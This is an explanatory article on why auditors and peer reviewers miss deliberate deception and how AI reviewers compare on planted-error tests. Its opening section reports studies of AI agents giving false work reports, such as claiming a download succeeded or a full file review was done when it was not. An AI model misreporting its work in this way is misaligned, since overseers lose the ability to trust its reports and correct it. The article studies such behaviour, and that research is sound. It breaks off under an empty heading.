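# Why human experts miss deliberate deception in documents, and whether AI reviewers miss it too

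## What detecting deception in documents involves and how it is measured

Detecting deception in a document means judging whether its author tried to make readers believe something the author knew to be false. Auditors make this judgment when they check a company's accounts, peer reviewers when they read a journal manuscript, and inspectors when they review a factory's safety records. For most of them it is a side task. An auditor mainly has to decide whether accounts are fairly stated, and a peer reviewer whether a paper deserves publication. Language models now do part of this reviewing, and much of what they review is produced by other language models. Human experts have a long record of approving documents designed to deceive them. Whether AI reviewers also miss deception depends on why human experts miss it.

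### Deception, fraud and honest error

A deceiver can use a false statement, an omission or misleading emphasis. Fraud is deception for gain in a document that others rely on. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules that many countries adopt. Its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) similarly defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". An honest error is a false or flawed statement that its author made without meaning to mislead. The same wrong number can be fraud or an honest error, depending on the author's intention.

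In accounting, a manager who alters shipping documents so that January's sales appear in December commits fraud, while a bookkeeper who accidentally enters an invoice twice makes an honest error. In a research paper, fraud might be a table of measurements from invented patients, and an honest error might be a column that shifted by one row when someone copied it between spreadsheets. A researcher who runs ten analyses and reports only the one that worked, knowing readers will assume it was the only one, deceives by omission, even if every printed number is correct.

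The third kind of document, the work report of an AI agent, is newer. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and it usually finishes by reporting what it did. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for deception by such agents, gives a clear case in which a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent tells the user that the download succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a false report that reads more like an honest error than a lie. A user asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said that they would now exist. But its code discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of the blocks did, so the tables were still missing. The agent found the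 fault only after the user complained.

Whether a language model knows or intends anything is disputed, and researchers who count false reports mostly avoid the question. Xu and colleagues give the agent the relevant facts, so that ignorance cannot explain a false statement. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, check only whether the agent's own transcript contradicts its claims about the work it did. Yang and colleagues use the broadest definition, which also includes claims that go beyond what the records support.

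The resulting figures are therefore not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) from real programming sessions. Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review. In 68% of runs the agents left at least one file unopened, and in 80% of those incomplete runs they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Neither the 37% nor the 80% is strictly a rate of deception, but the 80% comes closer because the agents had access to a record of what they had opened when they wrote.

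### Why a deceiver is harder to catch than a mistake

Unlike a mistake, deliberate deception is designed to pass the reviewer's checks. Suppose a clerk types 8,100 instead of 1,800 in a sales ledger. The invoice, delivery note and bank statement still show 1,800, because other people made those records for other reasons, so a routine comparison reveals the error. Someone who invents a sale knows about that comparison, so they write a matching invoice and delivery note, and perhaps ask a friendly customer to confirm the debt. Every comparison then shows a match. A check is evidence only to the extent that its result would be different if the document were false, and the deceiver works to remove that difference.

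*AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes the usual methods of concealing fraud. Fraudsters withhold evidence, forge signatures, hide side agreements and arrange for several colleagues to give the auditor the same false explanation. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. The PCAOB and the IAASB both warn that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. The IAASB adds that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter records and override controls.

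A reviewer sees at most a red flag, which is a feature that is more common when there is fraud but does not prove it. A missing contract is a red flag, but someone may have misfiled it. A ledger that does not balance is another, but it may contain an ordinary mistake. Noticing a red flag and working out that someone caused it deliberately are separate steps. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) reviews two earlier experiments in which fewer than half of audit partners detected fraud planted in case materials.

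### Who finds corporate fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, and management review found 13%. External auditors found 2%, although 83% of the victim organizations had external audits of their financial statements.

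That 2% makes external auditors look worse than they are. Nine in ten of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets. The median loss in those cases was $100,000, which can be too small to matter in a large company's accounts. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud closest to an external auditor's work.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases closer to that work, alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 152 of their 216 cases, someone other than the company's own board or management brought the alleged fraud to light. Dyck and colleagues credit employees with 17% of those 152, the media and industry regulators with 13% each, and auditors with 10.5%, although US law required these companies to have an annual audit. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard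 in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for fraud, but the Enron and WorldCom scandals had broken shortly before and may explain part of the rise. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, and Dyck and colleagues concede that some cases may have been gross negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

A bigger problem is that neither set of figures gives the auditors' success rate. Both include only frauds that came to light, so they leave out the frauds nobody found and the ones a board stopped early. An employee may also have reported something the auditor was about to find. To measure how good a reviewer is, an experimenter needs a set of documents, some deceptive and some honest, and has to know in advance which are which.

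### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and threshold

Two numbers describe the reviewer's verdicts on such a set. The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive documents that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest documents that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two. Picture the reviewer's suspicion of each document as a number. Honest documents score in a bell curve around a low average, deceptive ones in a curve of the same width around a higher average, and the reviewer flags whatever scores above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, with the standard deviation of the curves as the unit. The threshold, written c, is the position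 of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. The standard estimates, which also appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the average of the honest documents is 0 and a share F of them lies above the cut-off k, then k = −z(F). If the average of the deceptive documents is d′ and a share H of them lies above k, then d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(H) − z(F), and subtracting the midpoint between the averages from k gives c = k − d′/2. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of document apart. A positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence than a neutral one before flagging a document, and a negative c means that the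 reviewer needs less.

Take 1,000 documents of which 20 are deceptive, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 14 of the 20 deceptive documents and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Of the 112 flags, 14 are right, or 12.5%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.125

This reviewer distinguishes deceptive documents from honest ones reasonably well. With z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.10) = −1.28, its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 and its criterion (c) is about 0.4. Seven in eight of its accusations are still wrong because honest documents greatly outnumber deceptive ones. Changing the threshold reduces either false accusations or missed deceptions but increases the other, as the following table shows for three reviewers with the same sensitivity of 1.8.

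| Threshold c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Deceptive documents caught (of 20) | Honest documents flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 10% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| −0.4 | 90% | 30% | 18 | 294 | 6% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with a false accusation, though the rarity of fraud can by itself push a reviewer toward the top row. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing, because a reviewer who never flags anything judges 980 of the 1,000 documents correctly, more than the 896 for the reviewer in the middle row.

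The base rate matters just as much. If 37% of the documents were false, the share Yang and colleagues found among agents' reports, about 81% of flags would be correct at the same hit and false alarm rates. The base rate also changes with conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2% of Xu and colleagues' tool-use tasks under neutral conditions, and in 37% when the same tasks included an inducement such as pressure, a reward or a gap in the checking.

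A hit rate alone can be badly misleading, as an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with a longer account of the checking that had supposedly gone into them. Across the five models, the hit rate was at least 99% with every version of the account. But in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed, so the model was rejecting nearly everything. The result is weak evidence about concealed deception, because the errors were planted and a customer review that exposed each one was always visible.

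A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill, while one with a misplaced threshold may only need different instructions. Many studies of language models report AUROC, a single score that sums up a detector over all possible thresholds. But *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with the same AUROC can operate at very different thresholds. The simple formulas assume curves of equal width, though deceptive documents may well vary more than honest ones. A hit rate of exactly 100% would also make d′ infinite, so Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction to extreme rates.

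### AI reviewers and agentic judges

An AI reviewer, which many papers call an "LLM judge", is a language model used to judge a document or another model's output. In the simplest arrangement, it receives a text and instructions and returns a verdict. Chen and colleagues list code review, content moderation and compliance review among the present uses, and say AI reviewers are needed because models produce work far faster than people can check it.

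An agentic judge can also use tools. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), it usually has the full log of what an agent did and can run code, query databases and inspect files. If an agent reports that it moved 200 rows into a new database, an agentic judge can count the rows, while a text-only reviewer can only consider whether the report sounds right. Developers increasingly rely on such judges to grade agents because the logs are too numerous and too long for people to read. The verdicts may also feed into training, and Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success without examining the records rewards agents for what they report rather than what they did.

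AI reviewers supply much of the evidence about AI deception. Xu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to decide which agents had deceived, and on 100 sampled cases its verdicts matched the combined judgment of human annotators 97% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of AI reviewers in ordinary use, because the judge was given the true facts of each task. Smyth and colleagues likewise gave their judge a list of the files that the agent had left unread, which a reviewer in ordinary use would have to identify for itself.

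### Task, habit and circumstance

Why should a human weakness predict anything about a language model? It depends on where the weakness comes from.

Reviewers miss some deception because the documents contain no sign of it. If a forged invoice agrees with everything else in the file, no reader can detect the forgery from the file alone. Habits of judgment, such as taking a fluent author for a competent one, also cause reviewers to miss deception. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of these habits. They also learn from ratings, in which people say which of two answers they prefer and developers train the model toward the preferred kind.

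Other blind spots come from reviewers' circumstances. Reviewers get tired. Companies pay their own auditors, and Hobson and colleagues argue that auditors learn from tight budgets and poor appraisals of skeptical staff to avoid false alarms rather than to judge accurately. Auditors have some reason to fear exposing fraud. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was revealed in another way.

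AI reviewers should share the human weaknesses that come from the task or from recorded habits, but not those that come from fatigue or fees, since a model does not tire and has no client to lose. If AI reviewers catch something that was supposedly undetectable, the evidence was there and people overlooked it. If they show a failing that people blame on fatigue, either fatigue was the wrong explanation or the models have the same failing for a different reason.

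The unread files in Smyth and colleagues' experiment are a case of this last kind. The agents could take in all the material at once and were not tired, yet they skipped files in two runs out of three. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training can favor apparent success over actual success, but their experiment does not establish the cause. A shared failing is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Experiments that change one thing at a time provide stronger evidence. If adding the missing records reduces the failing, the task was at least partly responsible. If the failing varies with the wording or the supposed author while the evidence stays the same, habit is the more likely cause.

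What the experimenter put in the document also matters. Some studies use deliberate deception and others use honest errors. Chen and colleagues planted errors, while Brown and colleagues planted a false note saying that an expert had already judged the work. A planted error does not adapt to the reviewer, and the note tests only how easily an outside opinion sways the verdict. A reviewer could do well on both tests and still be deceived by an author who wrote with the check in mind.

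## Missing errors that are visible on the page

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong before they can suspect deception. Researchers study this step by planting errors in a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many of the errors the reviews mention. The researchers don't try to hide the errors, so these experiments are closer to a test of catching honest mistakes than of catching deception.

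### How many planted errors peer reviewers find

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish. Of the 420 reviewers they approached, 221 sent back a report. These reviewers mentioned two of the weaknesses on average, and 16% mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how many weaknesses they mentioned.

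The same year, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, who missed about two thirds of its major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment as part of a trial of reviewer training, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often reported biased randomization, where the way patients were assigned to treatments could favor one group. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

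In all three experiments, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. These hit rates don't show how often reviewers objected to something sound, so a low rate could mean that they failed to see the errors or that they saw them and didn't think them worth reporting.

### Did the reviewers stop once they had enough to reject?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the *BMJ*'s eight-error experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled listing three fatal flaws, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering a fuller list, which they never requested. She suggested that many reviewers would likewise "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to their jobs. If so, the experiment measured how many errors reviewers bothered to list,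 which could be fewer than they noticed.

Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of the rejecting reviewers mentioned the biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of the others. If most of the misses came from reviewers who stopped listing errors once they had decided to reject, the rejecting reviewers should have reported fewer. Greenhalgh is probably right that the counts understate what rejecting reviewers noticed, but her explanation doesn't cover reviewers who let the trial through without mentioning its biased randomization.

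Reviewers vary in effort and skill. In a study by Callaham and colleagues that also used a fictitious manuscript, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those they rated poorly. The content of the paper also affects how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of a clinical trial. The versions contained the same errors and differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, so those who read the positive version missed some errors that reviewers are able to find.

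### Inattention and irrelevant detail

People searching for one thing can miss another in plain view, even when they are experts. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancer. One set of scans included an added picture of a gorilla that was far larger than any nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The gorilla had no medical meaning, so missing it was not a diagnostic mistake. But a peer reviewer checking the statistics could similarly read past a contradiction in the description of the patients.

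Irrelevant detail can also weaken the effect of a clue that the reader has noticed, which is called the dilution effect. One explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A company with three signs of fraud resembles a typical fraud less if it also has a generous charity program, even if charity has nothing to do with fraud. Another is that participants assume an experimenter would only mention facts that matter, in which case the effect might be much weaker outside the laboratory.

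Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, favor the first explanation because auditors sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. They review earlier experiments in which the dilution effect appeared in auditors' judgments of fraud risk and persisted when the auditors had to answer for their decisions. Time pressure reduced the effect in one study of audit judgments, and in another, managers and partners were less prone to it than lower-ranking auditors.

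Their own first experiment used 108 graduate auditing students in Norway, 70 of whom were practicing auditors. The participants read about a company with three signs of fraud and estimated how likely management fraud was. They then read three more details, which experienced audit managers had helped choose because they did not indicate fraud, and estimated again. Some answered with a probability and others with a frequency, meaning a number of companies out of a larger group. When the extra details were favorable to the company, the estimates fell by 25 percentage points in the probability group and by 8 points in the frequency group. Unfavorable details raised the frequency group's estimates by 5 points, so irrelevant detail did not always dilute the signs of fraud.

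It's less clear that dilution made the judgments worse. Eilifsen and colleagues calculated the correct answer from the low base rate of fraud as about 8%. The probability group's first estimates were 54 points away from that on average, so most must have been far too high, and dilution brought them closer by lowering them. But the 8% comes from an earlier version of the case without the three signs of fraud, so the correct answer here may be higher. Either way, irrelevant facts should not change the estimate, and a manager who is hiding fraud can supply plenty of favorable but irrelevant facts. The experiment gave participants signs of fraud in a short description, with no deceptive document to search, so it tested how people weigh clues rather than whether they find them.

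### What this predicts for AI reviewers

A language model can take in a whole paper at once and has no other work competing for its time. If human reviewers missed errors only through haste or boredom, AI reviewers should report nearly all the errors in plain view. If reviewers miss errors because of how they direct their search, a model given only a general request to review a paper should also miss many, and it should find more with more specific instructions. If models are prone to anything like dilution, they should find a smaller share of the errors when given extra material.

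AI reviewers did poorly in the first careful tests. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing so that part of the reasoning no longer held, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. They compared AI reviews of these papers with AI reviews of copies that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling. For every system they tested, the faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness. This measure is indirect, because a review can mention an error without changing much overall. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also now old.

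*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from the same collection and checked directly whether each review listed the planted error as a weakness. The best system, built on a small model, did so for 27% of the papers. In some of the failures, the system identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. AI reviewers can therefore have the same gap between noticing and reporting that Greenhalgh described in people, and the log makes it possible to observe.

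### How FLAWS plants and scores errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test in which models look only for errors. Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference and used two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, to insert errors. The model listed a paper's main claims and, for each one, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim failed but the text still read coherently. A fresh copy of the model then removed errors that were invalid or too easy. Finally, the model searched the altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded any error it found.

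Only 39% of the errors that Gemini wrote and 7% of those that GPT 5 wrote passed all of these filters. The final search removed about half of the errors that reached it. Xi and colleagues also dropped files that would not compile and kept one error per paper from each model, which left 448 pairs of paper and error from Gemini and 265 from GPT 5, or 713 in all. Human annotators checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's to be valid scientific errors.

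A model taking the test receives the altered paper and returns up to ten excerpts that it considers wrong, with the most serious first. Each excerpt has a maximum length, because otherwise a model could score by quoting the entire paper. A program compares every excerpt with the passages that contain the planted error:

S = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one text into the other) / (number of words in the longer text)

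If two 20-word sentences differ in four words, S is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Any score above 0.5 counts as a hit. The program also compares runs of sentences within each passage, so that a partial quotation can count. A language model checks for a match separately, and a match by either method is enough. In 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, the automatic verdict matched theirs 246 times. The comparison of wording tests only location, though, so a model could in principle score a hit by quoting the right sentence for the wrong reason.

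| Model | Error in the top excerpt | In the top 3 | In the top 10 | Median number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of the gap between the models in the top-ten column comes from how readily each one flags a passage. GPT 5 returned twice as many excerpts as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found about twice as many errors when the top ten excerpts counted, but only about a fifth more when the top three did. Xi and colleagues did not check whether the other excerpts pointed to real problems, so the table shows hit rates but not false alarms. The hit rates are also lower than they would be for an ordinary sample of errors, because the filters removed the easy ones.

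### Newer models find most planted errors

Results from 2026 are much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors were misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. The table shows the two reviewers with the highest totals, GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models and has to retrieve cited papers and check calculations with code.

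| Planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Citation errors are the exception because most of them are not fully visible on the page, and a reader has to know what the cited paper found to catch them. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have learned enough of the machine learning literature to spot many of these errors from memory, but have learned less of the astrophysics literature.

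Detection rates varied widely between models. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught less than 2% in either field. Its small size may be the reason, but the result shows that training a model to write like a peer reviewer is not enough to make it find errors.

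Instructions mattered almost as much. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, a coding agent, with the same model and tools under two sets of instructions. With a general, one-sentence request, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors and 34% of the machine learning errors. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and 73%. Logs of the astrophysics runs show that after the general request the agent read the paper and replied without running any calculations, though it had the means to do so. After the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims. This supports the second prediction, because the agent could find the errors but didn't carry out the checks that would have exposed them when given only a general request.

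The errors tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) are closer to the errors of method in the medical experiments. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including problems with statistics, measurement and causal reasoning. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Pooling the results of all the systems raised the total to 93 because different models missed different errors, while running the same model three times added nothing.

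### How often the objections are wrong

In Litvak's experiment, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors by making 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were mistaken.

Zubeldia and colleagues did look at this, by running each reviewer on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are shares of flags rather than of documents. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Unaltered papers contain real mistakes, and flagging them helps an author correct a draft. But an editor who wanted to know which papers someone had tampered with would learn very little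 from the mere presence of a flag.

Users of such tools complain about false objections. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put the review system OpenAIReview online and collected 407 votes for its comments and 283 against. A language model that sorted the negative votes attributed 39% of them to comments about problems that did not exist. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes are weak evidence about the rest.

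### Long papers and extra material

Nguyen and colleagues also planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors when it reviewed each paper in a single pass. It caught 72% when OpenAIReview had it read one passage at a time, with the neighboring passages and a running summary of the paper so far. Detection improved substantially for false claims (from 67% to 83%) and flawed experiments (from 67% to 85%), which a reader can often catch only by connecting distant parts of a paper. It barely improved for small changes to formulas (from 46% to 47%), which a reader can catch on the spot.

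That pattern suggests that a model reading a long text in one pass loses track of connections across it. Another possible reason for the gain is that reading by passage produces more comments, and so more chances of catching an error.

The closest evidence on extra material comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and gave the submissions to two older open-weight models, with and without the papers' figures. Adding the figures lowered the share of planted errors found from 11% to 6% for one model and from 18% to 14% for the other, while the models gave the papers higher scores. Instructing the models to check claims against the results and figures raised the combined share from 12% to 22%.

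This resembles dilution, but figures are relevant to a paper, and these models may have had trouble processing images. A proper test would add irrelevant paragraphs to a paper without changing the error. Neither Alharbi nor Nguyen and colleagues did that, so it remains open whether irrelevant detail weakens AI reviewers as it weakens auditors.

### Where models now do better than human reviewers

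The best models caught around 70% of the planted errors in several of these experiments, while human reviewers caught 25% to 33% in separate experiments. But the papers and errors were different, and human reviewers write far fewer than 51 comments on a manuscript. A fair comparison would give both the same altered papers and also count false objections.

More direct evidence comes from papers that human reviewers had already approved. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. They checked all 316 errors it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor, but they judged 86 serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader. The 60 papers were not typical, since the checker had flagged each for at least one potentially serious mistake. Reviewers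 may also have noticed some of the mistakes and let them pass. In a separate test, the checker caught 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in separate copies of papers.

The models' advantage is in exhaustively checking formulas, numbers and consistency. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 papers, the AI systems wrote 61% of all the comments and a somewhat larger share of those on experiments and mathematics. Humans wrote 80% of the comments on matters such as novelty and scope. Nguyen and colleagues compared what each side commented on, but did not establish which side was more often right.

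### Errors that nobody tried to hide

A planted error usually leaves the evidence against it in place. Alharbi changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in an abstract but left the original figure in the results so that a reviewer could find the contradiction. Someone who wanted to deceive would have changed both. The errors in FLAWS are closer to deception in this respect, because the model could alter several passages to keep the text coherent. But Xi and colleagues required every error to be detectable from the paper alone, and a forger's errors don't have to be.

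Omissions are even closer to what a deceiver would do. The models found almost all of the mistakes Litvak first planted, so he made the test harder by deleting text. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one of these, he removed the details of a paper's preregistration, the public record of a study's plan made in advance, and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and excluded data. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and published the one that worked.

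## Working out that an inconsistency is deliberate

A reviewer who finds a contradiction in a document still has to work out whether it is deliberate, because the right response depends on the answer. Asking the author for a correction works well for a mistake, but a fraudster would learn from the request which part of the document to fix.

### Four frauds and 24 audit partners

Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, studied how auditors make this judgment. They asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases, each describing a real company. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed financial fraud. Many missed the fraud, but a few consistently detected it.

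Experience with fraud at work cannot easily explain the difference, because even partners rarely encounter it. Johnson and colleagues argue that the successful partners relied on what they had learned about deception in everyday life, where most people learn that it helps to ask what someone gains from a convenient story. Asking this is a version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what someone will do from what they want and believe. A chess player can predict an opponent's next move this way. An auditor reasons in the other direction, starting with a number that looks odd and asking whether management had a reason to produce it.

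Applied to a set of accounts, the strategy has five steps:

1. Form an expectation of what the accounts should show.
2. Compare it with what the company reported, and note any discrepancy.
3. Ask whether the discrepancy would help management reach one of its goals.
4. Weigh the innocent explanations.
5. Put the remaining discrepancies together and decide whether the accounts are misleading.

*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification* (Simon, 2008) describes the first three steps as the core of the approach. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem with innocent explanations, since a strange reading may come from a faulty sensor or an enemy's trick. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) develops Johnson and colleagues' model into a method that assesses those two possibilities separately, so that analysts don't settle for the first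 one that fits.

### One fraud, step by step

The fraud at Premier Financial Bancorp, which owned seven community banks in the United States, shows how the steps work together. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case from enforcement records. A bank's allowance for loan losses is the amount it sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover, and every dollar added to it reduces profit. Premier stated in its report for 2003 that its allowance followed accounting rules, but managers had concealed losses, recorded fictitious loans and "bump-dated" others, which means changing the due date so that an overdue loan looks current.

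An auditor who knows that local businesses are struggling would expect more of a bank's borrowers to fall behind and its allowance for loan losses to grow. If hardly any loans are overdue and the allowance is flat, that discrepancy would suit management, because a small allowance makes the bank look more profitable.

The auditor can check each innocent explanation against the records. If the bank chose its borrowers well, the records should show payments. If it granted extensions to customers who asked for them, there should be applications and approvals. Typing errors by a clerk should make some healthy loans look overdue. If every changed date makes a loan look healthier and none of the changes has any paperwork, deliberate concealment is the best explanation. The auditor can then contact the borrowers directly, which would also expose any loans that never existed.

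### How a deceiver interferes with the steps

The strategy also requires some idea of what management could have done. *Deception Tactics and Counterfeit Deception in Online Environments* (Mavlanova, Benbunan-Fich and Kumar, 2008) lists seven tactics from research based on Johnson and colleagues' theory. The first three in the table keep the victim from seeing what is there, and the other four lead the victim to believe something false. The accounting examples in the table are illustrations.

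| Tactic | What the deceiver does | Example in accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Leaves out important facts | The notes omit an agreement that lets a customer return the goods |
| Dazzling | Makes important facts hard to find | A large loss appears only in a long, technical footnote |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Management talks at length about a new product while its main business shrinks |
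| Mimicking | Copies the features of something legitimate | The company documents a loan so that it looks like a sale |
| Inventing | Makes something up | The company records sales to customers who do not exist |
| Relabeling | Describes something questionable in a favorable way | The company records everyday running costs as investments |
| Double play | Lets the victim believe they are gaining an advantage | Management reluctantly gives in on a small point, so the auditor stops looking for a larger one |

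Premier's managers invented loans and changed dates to make bad loans look like good ones. Both tactics put false entries in the records, which an auditor can test. Masking, or leaving information out, is harder to catch because only a reader who expected to see a fact can notice that it is missing. Auditors also tend to be less skeptical of a transaction left out of the books than of one recorded wrongly, perhaps because forgetting something is a common mistake.

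### Why the partners failed

Johnson and colleagues wrote a computer program that combined the detection strategy with sound accounting knowledge. The program detected the frauds in the cases they had given the partners, so the partners had enough evidence to detect them too.

The researchers then put faults into the program's accounting knowledge, based on the errors each partner had made. For instance, a program with incorrect information about how companies may value their inventory could detect an odd inventory figure without pursuing it. The faulty programs reproduced 84 of the 96 outcomes (87.5%) from 24 partners with four cases each. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful partners failed because flaws in their accounting knowledge kept them from applying the strategy to financial statements.

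The match is weaker evidence than the 87.5% suggests. Since the researchers based the faults on the partners' own errors, the programs show only that gaps in knowledge could have produced these failures. A stronger test would use the same faults to predict each partner's verdict on new cases. The experiment also included no honest companies, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

### Seeing through management's story without finding the fraud

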